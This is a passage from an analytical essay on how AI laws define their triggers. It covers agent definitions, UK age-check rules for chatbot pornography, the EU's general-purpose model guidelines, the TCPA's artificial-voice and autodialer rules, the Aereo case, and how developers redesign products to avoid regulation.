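Whether a bank can block AI agents depends partly on how the agents connect. Payment law has a category for companies that initiate payments from a customer's account at another bank. These companies need authorisation, but once they have it, banks must give them access unless there are objective reasons to refuse, such as evidence of fraud. An agent developer could avoid this category by having its software operate the customer's ordinary banking page and arguing, as Perplexity did about shopping, that the customer is acting. But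 the developer would then lack that right of access, and the bank would be freer to block it. A developer may therefore prefer to be regulated, much as an AI company may want its assistant to count as a search engine to get Google's data.

### Legal definitions of an agent

US law defined software agents long before language models appeared. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew its terms. A federal statute of 2000 uses a similar definition and upholds these contracts as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

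The definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that reserves a table and a shop's program that automatically accepts orders. This breadth does little harm because the law uses the definition to confirm that contracts are valid, not to decide who needs a permit or a safety test. If a person reviews the order, the program may fall outside the definition, but the person's approval can form the contract instead, so there is little to gain by adding a human reviewer.

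In their official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), the drafters assumed that programs would act within preset instructions, but suggested that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to include programs that learned to act autonomously. The Act sometimes lets a person cancel a transaction after making an error with another party's electronic agent, but it doesn't clearly cover a buyer whose own agent makes the error, for example by ordering six tables instead of one that seats six.

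Nannini and colleagues found no internationally agreed definition of an AI agent, but expected a revised international standard on AI terminology to address this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed distinguishing agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Gardhouse and colleagues define agents as systems that can independently pursue complex goals with limited human oversight.

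If that last definition triggered safety duties, a developer could escape them by adding nominal supervision, as with a permit law for unsupervised agents. Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on what the software can do outside itself, such as spend money, send messages or change records, because developers would be reluctant to give up those abilities. But a bank's standing-order system also spends money without anyone reviewing each payment, so the definition would need to require something more, such as a model that chooses its own steps.

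## Text, image, voice and video as triggers

Some laws apply only to certain forms of output, such as images or voice. Text, images and voice once came from different products, so lawmakers could regulate one without affecting the others. The multimodal version of the imaginary assistant produces all three, and a user can switch between them by asking.

### Erotic chatbots that write and erotic chatbots that draw

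The user-to-user duties in the UK *Online Safety Act 2023* don't cover a chatbot's private replies, but the Act's separate rules on pornography can. Section 79 covers pornographic content that a provider publishes or displays on its own service. This includes content an automated tool generates in response to a prompt, even if only the person who typed the prompt can see it. Content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that its producer made it solely or principally for sexual arousal.

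Since January 2025, providers of such content have had to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. They must also keep a written record of their methods and publish a summary. The rules apply if a service has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK. Ofcom points out that a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK is enough to bring a search or user-to-user service under the Act, but not a pornography service.

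Section 79 exempts content that consists only of text. The exemption still applies if emojis, other symbols or a non-pornographic GIF accompany the text. If a chatbot produces the same explicit story in several formats, section 79 applies as follows.

| Format | Must the provider check ages? |
|---|---|
| Text, with or without emojis | No |
| Text with an explicit picture | Yes, for the picture |
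| Speech generated by the chatbot | Yes |
| Text that the user's phone reads aloud | Probably not, because the service displays only text |

These rules therefore allow a text-only chatbot to engage a thirteen-year-old in explicit role-play without any age check. A chatbot that also makes explicit images must keep children away from the images, but not from the role-play, so its developer could put the age check on the image feature alone.

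A chatbot that produces only text has no duty to check ages under section 81, even if it writes erotica. This can be easy to miss because Ofcom says a chatbot is unregulated only if it can't generate pornographic content, and one that writes erotica doesn't meet that condition.

The exemption probably reflects how Britain already treated pornography. Bookshops sell erotic novels without asking for identification, while only licensed sex shops may sell the most explicit films. An earlier age-check law, the Digital Economy Act 2017, also covered moving images, still images and sound but not writing. The exemption may be reasonable for novels, which are the same for every reader, but it is hard to justify for a chatbot, which can address a child by name, respond to what the child says and make the next message more explicit.

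### The Novi investigation

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, an AI character companion service. Ofcom (2026) estimated that in late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom was concerned that Novi might not have effective age checks to keep children away from pornography.

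Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36, which apply to user-to-user services, rather than the rules for providers' own pornography. Section 12 requires user-to-user services to protect children from harmful content, and section 36 requires a written record of whether children are likely to use the service. This choice would make sense if people can share the characters they create on Joi.com, because Ofcom regards everything a shared character produces as user-generated content. Section 79 excludes user-generated content from its definition of a provider's pornography, so Ofcom would need the user-to-user duties to regulate it.

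The user-to-user duties leave the same gap for text, because the pornography they require services to shield children from also excludes text-only material. If Joi.com's characters produced explicit writing but no explicit images or audio, Ofcom would struggle to bring this case under either set of rules.

Ofcom still listed the investigation as open in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December, so the case does not yet show how the text exemption applies to a companion chatbot.

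Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for running Undress.cc, an AI service that turned photographs of clothed people into nude images, without age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* concerned section 81, the age-check duty for providers' own pornography. The trigger easily covered the product because its output was pictures. But the duty protects children who might see the pictures, not the people in them, so an adult who passed an age check could have kept making nude images of colleagues without the company breaching section 81.

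### Language, images and video in the EU guidelines

The breadth that makes a model general-purpose under the EU AI Act is hard to measure, so the European Commission issued guidelines with an easier test on 18 July 2025, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reported. A model is presumptively general-purpose, in the ordinary sense of the word, if it meets both of these conditions:

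1. Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations. (The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is separate.)
2. It can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

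According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, 10²³ operations is typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with one billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³. One with 70 billion parameters would need only about 240 billion tokens. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

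Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's admission that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A weather model can use a great deal of compute and still only forecast the weather. The second condition, which concerns the type of content a model can generate, excludes many such models. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so models that generate language can usually do more kinds of task. It accepted that image and video models have a narrower range but included them because they can produce such varied content.

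The guidelines' own examples show that meeting the two conditions doesn't settle the matter.

| Model, with enough training compute | Generates a listed output? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text from the internet | Yes | Yes |
| Only transcribes speech | Yes, text | No, because its task is too narrow |
| Only plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Only models the weather or physical systems | No | No |

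Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares this version with an earlier working paper, which set the figure at 10²² and would have created a "rebuttable presumption". In the final version the two conditions are only "an indicative criterion". The Commission also accepts that a model that fails the test may still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

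### A model that outputs only actions

Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model to use a computer. The model takes a screenshot and an instruction, and outputs only mouse movements and keystrokes. It can book travel, edit photographs, fill in tax forms and manage a shop's stock. These are distinct tasks, so if the model performs them competently, it appears to meet the Act's definition.

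It is less clear whether the model meets the guidelines' test. When it types an email, its keystrokes spell out sentences, so the company would struggle to deny that the model generates text. If the model could only move and click the mouse, the company could say that it outputs coordinates rather than text, even though it could write the same email by clicking on an on-screen keyboard. A sensible regulator would look at the email rather than the clicks, but on that reading almost any capable computer-using model would count as generating language.

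Robots are harder to fit into the test. A model that outputs joint movements might fold laundry, stack shelves and load a dishwasher without producing language, images or video. It would fail the second condition however many household tasks it could do. The company might then have to rely on the Act's broad definition to decide whether it had duties.

Many robot models also start out as language models. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented a robot's movements as text tokens, the same format it used for words. A model like this meets the second condition if it can answer questions as well as move an arm. If a developer trained it further until it could only produce movements, it would no longer meet that condition, even if it became more useful and more dangerous. The company that made the original language model would keep its own duties.

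The list of outputs is therefore a guide to the products that dominated the market in 2025. A regulator can treat a versatile action model as an exception, but this gives developers less certainty, and certainty was the main reason for having a simple test. The guidelines also don't bind the EU's courts, so a company could follow the test and still lose in court over the definition.

### Artificial voices on the telephone

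The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". With some exceptions, callers need the recipient's prior express consent to use such a voice when calling a mobile phone or a home. Recipients can sue for $500 per violation, and a court can triple this if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. A campaign of 100,000 unlawful calls could therefore lead to $50 million in damages before any tripling.

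In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the 1991 Act, published a ruling that "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes current AI technologies that generate human voices. It reasoned that voice cloning artificially simulates a human voice, and that the Act has no exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent.

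The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 extends naturally to voice cloning, though Congress could not have had that technology in mind. "Artificial" describes where the voice comes from and doesn't require any particular machine. Because "or" joins the two adjectives, the words need not be recorded in advance, so the phrase can cover an AI agent that composes each sentence during the call. Callers have escaped the Act's separate rule on automatic diallers more easily because it refers to a particular way of generating numbers.

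The rule's purpose also still applies. Congress found that people considered automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever their content. A company that doesn't need a person to speak can make far more calls for the same money, whether it uses a recording or a language model. The rule applies even if a call deceives no one, because deception was not the main concern. It covers an obviously robotic voice, and it permits a perfect imitation of a human one if the recipient has consented.

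The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million under a different law, which prohibits sending false caller identification with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. That law would have applied in the same way if an impressionist had recorded the message.

The voice rule can also cover calls that cause little nuisance. Suppose the imaginary assistant calls a restaurant to book a table, and the owner takes reservations on a mobile phone. This is a single call that the owner wants, but it uses an artificial voice. The user or developer could argue that the owner consented to booking calls by advertising the number. Whether that consent covers artificial voices could be disputed, and the answer would affect every agent that makes calls for its users.

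The voice rule does not cover written messages. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that text messages did not use a prerecorded "voice" because they made no audible sound. A company could avoid the rule by moving its AI sales campaign from calls to texts, though other parts of the Act might still apply.

### What McLaughlin changed

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* made the FCC's ruling on AI voices less authoritative. The case concerned another technology named in the 1991 Act, the "telephone facsimile machine". McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued over unsolicited faxes. During the case, the FCC interpreted the Act to exclude faxes received through an online service. The lower courts treated that interpretation as binding, which greatly weakened McLaughlin's case.

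They relied on the Hobbs Act, which gives appeals courts exclusive power to determine the validity of certain agency orders. Someone who disagreed with an FCC order could challenge it directly in an appeals court within 60 days, but many courts had held that a district court couldn't reject it later in a private lawsuit. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Hobbs Act doesn't prevent a district court from doing so. The district court must interpret the underlying statute for itself, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

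A person who sues over an AI-generated call can cite the FCC's 2024 ruling, but must also persuade the judge that the statute's words support it. This should be easy when a cloned voice reads a script, mainly because the statute's word "artificial" describes such a voice. A court could reach the same result even if the FCC had never ruled.

Other uses of AI leave more room for disagreement:

- **Conversation with an AI agent.** The rule on calls to homes covers an artificial voice used "to deliver a message". A company could argue that an agent that answers questions is holding a conversation instead. The rule on mobile phones doesn't contain those words, so the argument would be weaker there.
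- **Accent software.** A call-centre worker speaks, and software changes the worker's accent before the customer hears it. The sound is partly artificial, but a person chooses every word and can make only one call at a time. The nuisance that concerned Congress is no greater than in an ordinary call.

Courts in different parts of the country may now answer these questions differently. Within weeks of the decision, two federal courts disagreed about another part of the 1991 Act, its do-not-call provisions. In July 2025 a court in Illinois held that a text message was not a "telephone call" under those provisions, while one in Oregon held that it was. Companies that call people nationwide may have to follow the stricter reading until appeals courts resolve such conflicts.

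### Keeping the content and changing the format

One way to judge an output-based trigger is to keep the content the same, change its format and see whether the harm changes. If the New Hampshire message had arrived as an unsigned text, voters would not have heard what seemed to be the president speaking, and the deception would have been less convincing. A trigger based on imitation of a recognisable voice would fit that harm well. It would fit better than the 1991 wording, which also covers voices that don't deceive anyone.

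Whether the medium matters in pornography depends on whom the rule protects. A realistic nude image of a colleague can circulate as if it were a photograph, which a written description can't do in the same way, so a rule limited to images would be reasonable if its purpose was to protect the person depicted. That limit makes less sense for protecting a child in a sexual conversation with a chatbot, because the chatbot can pressure or sexualise the child in writing alone. Explicit pictures may make the experience worse, but reading the same sentences aloud adds little. Parliament could keep the exemption for novels and withdraw it for text that a chatbot generates in response to a user.

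The Commission uses its list of outputs as evidence that a model is versatile, not that it poses a particular harm. If two models can do the same range of office work, the one that reports back in sentences isn't necessarily more general than the one that only clicks. Language was a good indicator of versatility when nearly every versatile model was a chatbot, but it becomes a worse one as developers train models to act without writing. The definition in the Act can still cover those models.

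## How developers redesign products to avoid a trigger

A company whose chatbot writes erotica can stay outside the UK's age-check rules for pornography by leaving out pictures and speech. Developers can avoid most feature-based triggers through similar design changes, which take several forms.

### Five ways to redesign a product

The most direct way to avoid a trigger is to remove the feature. If the developer of the imaginary assistant withdrew group chat, the developer would no longer run a user-to-user service in the UK. A developer loses little by removing a feature few people want, but a great deal if users chose the product because of it.

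A developer can also keep the feature but move it to a separate product or company. For example, a sister company could run group chat as a separate app, with a button that sends a thread to the assistant and brings back the reply. Users would hardly notice the change. The sister company would have the user-to-user duties but no control over the model, and the company that trained the model might have no such duties.

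Sometimes users or third parties supply the missing part. An agent maker might ship an agent without a payment tool and let users add a connector that a volunteer wrote. The user then has a shopping agent that no single company sold.

Developers can also switch a feature off in one country, usually by checking where a user's internet connection appears to be. People can get around this with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

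The easiest method is to describe the product differently. Tesla argued that it needed no California permit partly on the grounds that drivers had to supervise the software, and an employer can describe a single click as human review. A new description helps only if the trigger depends on how the company describes its product, as triggers based on marketing or intended purpose do.

### When a redesign pays

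The law professor Tim Wu, in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), compares the programmer to a tax lawyer, who looks for places where a law's goals differ from its actual limits. People who find a law burdensome can try to change it, by lobbying or litigation, or try to avoid it. One way to avoid it is evasion, which means breaking the law while lowering the chance of punishment, as a bank robber does by wearing a mask. Another is what the legal scholar Leo Katz calls "avoision", which means exploiting the gap between a law's purpose and its wording without breaking it. Wu's example is a pornographer who adds serious essays about marriage to a book of photographs, and a developer who redesigns a product to fall outside a trigger is doing the same thing.

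Wu illustrates the economics with a driver who would gain $50 by driving at 80 miles per hour where the limit is 55. A one-in-five chance of a $500 fine costs $100 on average, so the driver keeps to the limit. A $40 radar detector that always works removes that risk, so the driver can speed and come out $10 ahead. Raising the fine would then make no difference, because the driver weighs the gain only against the price of the detector.

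A developer can reason in much the same way. Let *C* be the cost of complying with a law, *R* the cost of redesigning the product, and *V* the value the product loses as a result. Redesign pays when:

*C* > *R* + *V*

Suppose a law on companion chatbots would cost a developer £2 million a year. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Change | *R* (£m) | *V* (£m) | *R* + *V* (£m) | Does it pay? | Does the danger remain? |
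|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the persona and rewrite the advertisements | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Stop unprompted questions about feelings | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Yes | Partly |
| Move the persona to a sister company's app | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Switch the chatbot off in that country | 0.10 | 3.00 | 3.10 | No | Not there, if the block works |
| Delete all memory of earlier conversations | 0.20 | 5.00 | 5.20 | No | Partly |

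The inequality doesn't include harm to users, so a developer that cares only about cost will rename the persona, which protects nobody. If the law applied whatever the persona's name, the cheapest remaining change would be to stop the emotional questions, which might do some good. Lawmakers can therefore influence which redesign a company chooses by writing the trigger so that cheap changes that leave the danger in place don't avoid it.

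Software updates lower *R*. A developer can rewrite a model's instructions, send the change to users in one country the same evening, count how many leave, and reverse it a week later. Wu also notes that programmers can tailor behaviour very precisely to a particular loophole, which was harder with earlier technology.

Modular agents also lower *V*. Suppose that removing a payment tool would cost a developer £5 million in lost sales, because people want an agent that can buy things. If nine in ten of those customers would stay and add someone else's connector, the loss falls to £0.5 million. If compliance costs £2 million, removing the tool becomes cheaper than complying, when previously it was more expensive.

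Wu expected avoidance to appeal mainly to large, disorganised groups. Such groups struggle to fund lobbying because it also benefits people who never contributed, whereas a radar detector benefits the driver who buys it. Wu's main example is music file-sharing. Copyright owners had relied on suing the few companies able to distribute music on a large scale, but programs such as KaZaA let listeners exchange songs without such a company.

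AI companies don't fit this description, since they are few and well organised. They can lobby and redesign at the same time, and some have sought exemptions for their own products in state chatbot bills. Wu's account of the people a law protects is more relevant. The music industry responded to file-sharing with lawsuits, lobbying and technical countermeasures, but the people who benefit from US state taxes did very little as online and mail-order shopping eroded those taxes. Teenagers who use companion apps and job applicants rejected by software are similarly scattered, so they are unlikely to respond to avoidance unless a regulator acts for them.

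### The autodialer and the stored list

The rule on artificial voices in the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 has adapted well to AI, but the Act's rule on dialling equipment has worked less well. It restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The definition covers equipment with the "capacity" to "store or produce" numbers for dialling, "using a random or sequential number generator". Random dialling sometimes reached emergency lines, and sequential dialling could occupy every line in a business at once.

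Telemarketers later moved to predictive diallers, which work through a list and estimate when a sales agent will be free to talk. Cook (2023), in *"Pleas" Don't Hang Up*, describes how the FCC tried to keep these diallers within the Act. In 2003 it decided that they counted as autodialers, and in 2015 it said that "capacity" included a device's potential functions. In 2018 a federal appeals court set aside the 2015 interpretation, partly because that reading could make someone liable for texting a friend an invitation from a smartphone. Other appeals courts then split three to three on what counted as an autodialer.

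Noah Duguid brought the case that settled the question after Facebook kept texting him that someone had tried to log in to his account. He had never had an account, and he couldn't get the messages to stop. Facebook's system sent them automatically to numbers stored in a database and didn't generate any numbers. Duguid argued that the words about a number generator applied only to "produce" and not to "store", and that the law therefore covered equipment that stored numbers and dialled them.

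In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Facebook. It held that, on the most natural reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applies to both "store" and "produce". It added that Duguid's reading would make virtually every modern mobile phone an autodialer. Duguid warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", so the definition would cover little. The Court answered that it could not rewrite the Act to update it. It also declined to classify devices by how much human involvement they needed, because it did not want to decide "how much automation is too much".

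Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the ruling left predictive dialling outside the ban as long as the call used no artificial or prerecorded voice.

The move to stored lists is weak evidence of avoidance. A list of likely customers is worth more to a seller than random numbers, and for years after 2003 the FCC treated equipment that dialled from lists as covered by the Act, so switching offered little legal protection. Nobody showed that Facebook had designed its login alerts with the Act in mind. The technology changed for commercial reasons, while the legal definition stayed the same. Since April 2021, however, callers have had a legal reason to keep number generators out of their equipment.

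### Lawsuits and calls after the ruling

The National Consumer Law Center's *What Has the U.S. Supreme Court Done?* (2021) predicted that hundreds of millions of previously unlawful calls and texts would no longer need consent. The Court thought Duguid's warning of a "torrent of robocalls" was greatly overstated because the ban on artificial voices remained (reproduced in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2021).

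*Expanding Litigation Pathways* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2024) counts lawsuits under the Act. The study was done for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants fewer such lawsuits.

| Year | Federal cases | Of which class actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,427 | 1,257 |
| 2021 | 1,620 | 816 |
| 2022 | 1,428 | 746 |
| 2023 | 1,534 | 878 |

The fall in filings fits the timing of the ruling. Plaintiffs filed about 190 cases a month in the first quarter of 2021 and about 117 a month in the rest of the year. But the trend depends on the database. Cook searched the federal courts' own system by type of case and found a rise, from 925 cases in the year before the ruling (77 a month) to 1,691 in the seventeen months after it (99 a month).

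Either way, litigation recovered. TCPAWorld's *April TCPA Filings Off the Chart* (2026) reports 255 class actions in April 2026, the most in any month so far, and 856 in the first four months of the year, close to the Chamber's figure for all of 2023.

Autodialer claims continued for a time. Cook examined 75 decisions. In 53 of them, courts considered whether a claim could proceed beyond its opening stage, and they allowed 22 to continue. Cook concludes that most of those would eventually fail on the merits. A company with no number generator might therefore still have to pay lawyers to prove that it has none.

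Plaintiffs also relied on other parts of the Act. Brown and colleagues report that about 98% of the cases filed in 2022 and 2023 included a do-not-call claim. The do-not-call rules apply to marketing calls whatever equipment makes them, so a caller can't avoid the rules by changing its dialler. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a federal appeals court narrowed this route in July 2026 by holding that texts are not "telephone calls" for the purposes of private do-not-call lawsuits.

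State legislatures also responded to *Duguid* with broader laws, as McDermott's *2024 Updates to State Mini-TCPA Laws* (2025) describes, and Goodwin expected more in 2026 (*Consumer Financial Services*, 2026). Florida's 2021 law covered systems that automatically selected *or* dialled numbers. In May 2023 the state narrowed it to systems that do both. Plaintiffs filed 147 cases under the law that year before the change, and 70 in the remaining seven months. The same amendment also required people to reply "STOP" to unwanted texts before suing over them, so the new wording wasn't the only cause of the drop.

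The effect on calls is much less clear. Americans received about 46 billion robocalls in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports 4.2 billion for April 2026, an annual rate of about 50 billion. Automated texts rose far more, from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

*Duguid* may have contributed to the rise in texts, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't attribute the rise to the ruling. From June 2021, three months after the decision, large phone companies had to authenticate the caller's number on voice calls. The requirement didn't cover texts, so spammers had a separate reason to switch to them. Many spammers also ignore consent rules, so the narrower definition makes little difference to them.

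### Aereo's tiny antennas

Aereo was a New York company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet without paying the broadcasters. The Copyright Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right to perform their works publicly. The Supreme Court explained in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc* (2014) that this includes transmitting a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". Congress amended the Act in 1976 to cover cable television, after the Court decided that cable systems did not perform the programmes they relayed.

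Aereo's system, as described in Techdirt's *Supreme Court Uses The Bizarre 'Looks Like A Cable Duck' Test* (2014), worked like this:

1. It did nothing until a subscriber chose a programme.
2. It then picked up the broadcast through an antenna assigned to that subscriber alone.
3. It converted the signal into data and saved it in a file for that subscriber.
4. It sent the contents of the file to the subscriber's device over the internet.

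If ten thousand people watched the same football match, Aereo used ten thousand antennas and made ten thousand files. One antenna could have received the match, but the others gave Aereo a legal advantage, because it could argue that each transmission went to a single person and so none went to the public. A federal appeals court in New York had accepted a similar argument in 2008 about a cable company's remote video recorder. When Aereo's case reached the same court, a dissenting judge called its system a contrivance, over-engineered to take advantage of a loophole. The design is unusually good evidence of intent, because it is hard to think of another reason for it.

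The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo. The majority, quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Rules Against Aereo Internet TV Service*, found the service "highly similar" to the cable systems that Congress had meant to cover in 1976. The differences were more in the delivery technology than in the service itself, and they were not enough to take Aereo outside the Act.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called this "guilt by resemblance", as JD Supra reports. In his view Aereo did not perform anything, because its subscribers chose what to watch and the machine only responded to their commands. He likened each antenna to a library card, according to Techdirt. He also predicted that courts would struggle to decide which services resembled cable closely enough. For example, a service might transmit only recorded programmes, which cable companies did not offer remotely in 1976. The majority's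 ruling left that question open, because the ruling concerned programmes that subscribers watched at about the same time as the broadcast, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc* (2014).

Aereo then argued that its similarity to cable systems qualified it for the statutory licence that lets them retransmit broadcasts. The Copyright Office and a district court disagreed, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Its service was similar enough to cable to infringe copyright but not to obtain the licence, which makes Scalia's worry about unpredictability look reasonable.

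The Court disregarded the product's design in *Aereo* but not in *Duguid*, and much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. The statute in *Aereo* covers "any device or process," which is broad enough to treat a field of antennas like one large antenna. In *Duguid*, the statutory definition names a number generator, so it is much harder to apply to equipment without one.

### Motive in recent AI cases

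AI companies' motives are usually harder to establish than Aereo's, because software updates rarely leave evidence as revealing as Aereo's hardware. In the best-documented examples, companies switch products off by region. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025, gives no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, though they may use other companies' products that contain the models. Meta had earlier said that it was withholding similar models because European regulation was unpredictable. This shows that Meta wanted to avoid EU rules in general, but not that it planned to escape a particular trigger.

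In September 2025 Apple withheld Live Translation, an AI feature for its earphones, from EU users. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to make some features work with other companies' devices. Apple was also calling for the Act's repeal, so it may have withheld a popular feature partly to pressure legislators. The feature reached the EU that December, so Apple had at most postponed the duty, while gaining some publicity for its campaign.

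The shopping assistant in Perplexity's browser runs on the customer's own computer, which helped Perplexity against Amazon. There is no proof that Perplexity chose this design for legal reasons. Browsers normally run on the user's computer, and the design would make sense even if the computer-access statute didn't exist.

No court or regulator appears to have found that any of these three companies changed its product to escape a trigger. An investigator trying to prove this could read internal messages and check whether the change came just before a law took effect, whether it had any other commercial purpose, and whether the company removed a tool and then showed users how to restore it.

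### Defences in the wording of a law

Courts can read a trigger by its substance, as the Supreme Court did in *Aereo* and the EU's Court of Justice did, in a similar way, with SCHUFA's credit scores. Such a reading can deter avoidance even if judges adopt it only occasionally. Suppose the developer in the invented example renames its persona for £0.15 million, and there is a probability *p* that a court will later reject the change. If it does, the developer must also pay the £2 million cost of compliance and a £5 million penalty. The expected cost of renaming, in millions of pounds, is therefore 0.15 + 7*p*, which exceeds the £2 million cost of complying from the start if *p* is 27% or more. But an honest developer with an unusual design faces the same uncertainty.

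Lawmakers can also write "capable of" into the trigger, so that a company can't escape it by leaving a function unused. The history of the autodialer shows the risk of this wording. The 1991 Act said "capacity", and when the FCC extended that word to potential functions, the Act seemed to cover every smartphone. In 2022, according to Brown and colleagues, another appeals court required a present capacity and evidence that the caller had used it. That reading is manageable for callers, but it largely defeats the purpose of writing "capacity" into the law.

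The difficulty is greater for AI, since a general model can do almost anything that a suitable prompt and tool allow, and an update can add abilities it lacks. California's phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs" has no stated limit of this kind. A more workable version might cover what a product can do as supplied, plus anything an ordinary user can switch on by following the developer's instructions. A developer would then be responsible for an agent's ability to make payments if it had published a guide to adding a payment connector, but not if customers had added that ability by rewriting the software.

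Anti-avoidance clauses address the redesign itself. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its quantitative thresholds, a rule aimed at moving features into separate products. The Digital Services Act withholds its exemption for minor features from a company that combined two services to avoid the rules. Both clauses depend on purpose, so a regulator has to prove why a company acted. The UK's general anti-abuse rule for tax relies less on motive. It applies to tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Wu cites the tax scholar David Weisbach's argument that broad anti-abuse standards are more efficient than detailed rules against each form of avoidance. Such standards may suit tax better than software, though, because nobody yet knows what counts as an ordinary agent, whereas tax authorities have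 long experience of ordinary transactions.

A law can also attach its duties to a company or its conduct, regardless of the equipment or product involved. If a developer had to assess the risks of its model wherever people used it, moving group chat to a sister company would not remove that duty. The do-not-call rules are the closest thing to a test of this approach, and their continued use after *Duguid* is fairly good evidence for it. The July 2026 ruling on texts shows that the approach still has limits, because someone has to define the conduct, and the term "telephone call" also left a way around the rules. Such a duty also works badly when a volunteer supplies the dangerous part, since the developer may have no relationship with that person.

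### Lawful design and desirable redesign

A developer can object that these defences punish people for obeying the law. If a companion chatbot statute covers only products that ask unprompted questions, a company that removes the questions has read the statute correctly. Engineers need to know the boundary before they build, and a court that moves it afterwards makes every design risky. The objection has some force in *Aereo*, where the company had relied on an argument that an appeals court had accepted six years earlier. It is weaker when the law includes an anti-avoidance rule from the start and the only penalty for a first mistake is having to start complying.

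Many redesigns are what lawmakers hoped for. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and said that regulators' questions were among its reasons. A day earlier, senators had introduced the GUARD Act, which has a similar aim. Even if the company had acted only to escape future regulation, the change would protect children just as well as one made out of concern for them, provided the age checks work. An anti-avoidance rule based on motive alone would then penalise a change the senators wanted.

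A better rule would compare the danger before and after the redesign. A developer that withdraws group chat to avoid compliance work has still stopped strangers from reaching children through its product, so there is no reason to keep the duties that dealt with strangers. The assistant's private conversations may be as dangerous as before, but the user-to-user duties never covered them, and an anti-avoidance clause can't fix that gap.

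## Capability, compute, company size and harm as alternative triggers

Instead of regulating features, lawmakers could apply a law to a model based on the computing power behind it, its test results, the size of its developer or the harm it causes. A developer can't escape any of these triggers by withdrawing group chat or renaming a persona, but each becomes less effective over time for a different reason.

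### Training compute in the EU, California and New York

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good results). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers that meet this threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. Developers that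 meet only the compute threshold publish a high-level report.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York law and a similar one in Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The best argument for compute is that developers can calculate it before training starts. Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second, so a training run would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praises the thresholds for giving the law a clear and narrow scope, though it thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better.

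A compute trigger also seemed hard to avoid, because a developer that used less compute would end up with a weaker model, but that is becoming less true.

### How ability has separated from training compute

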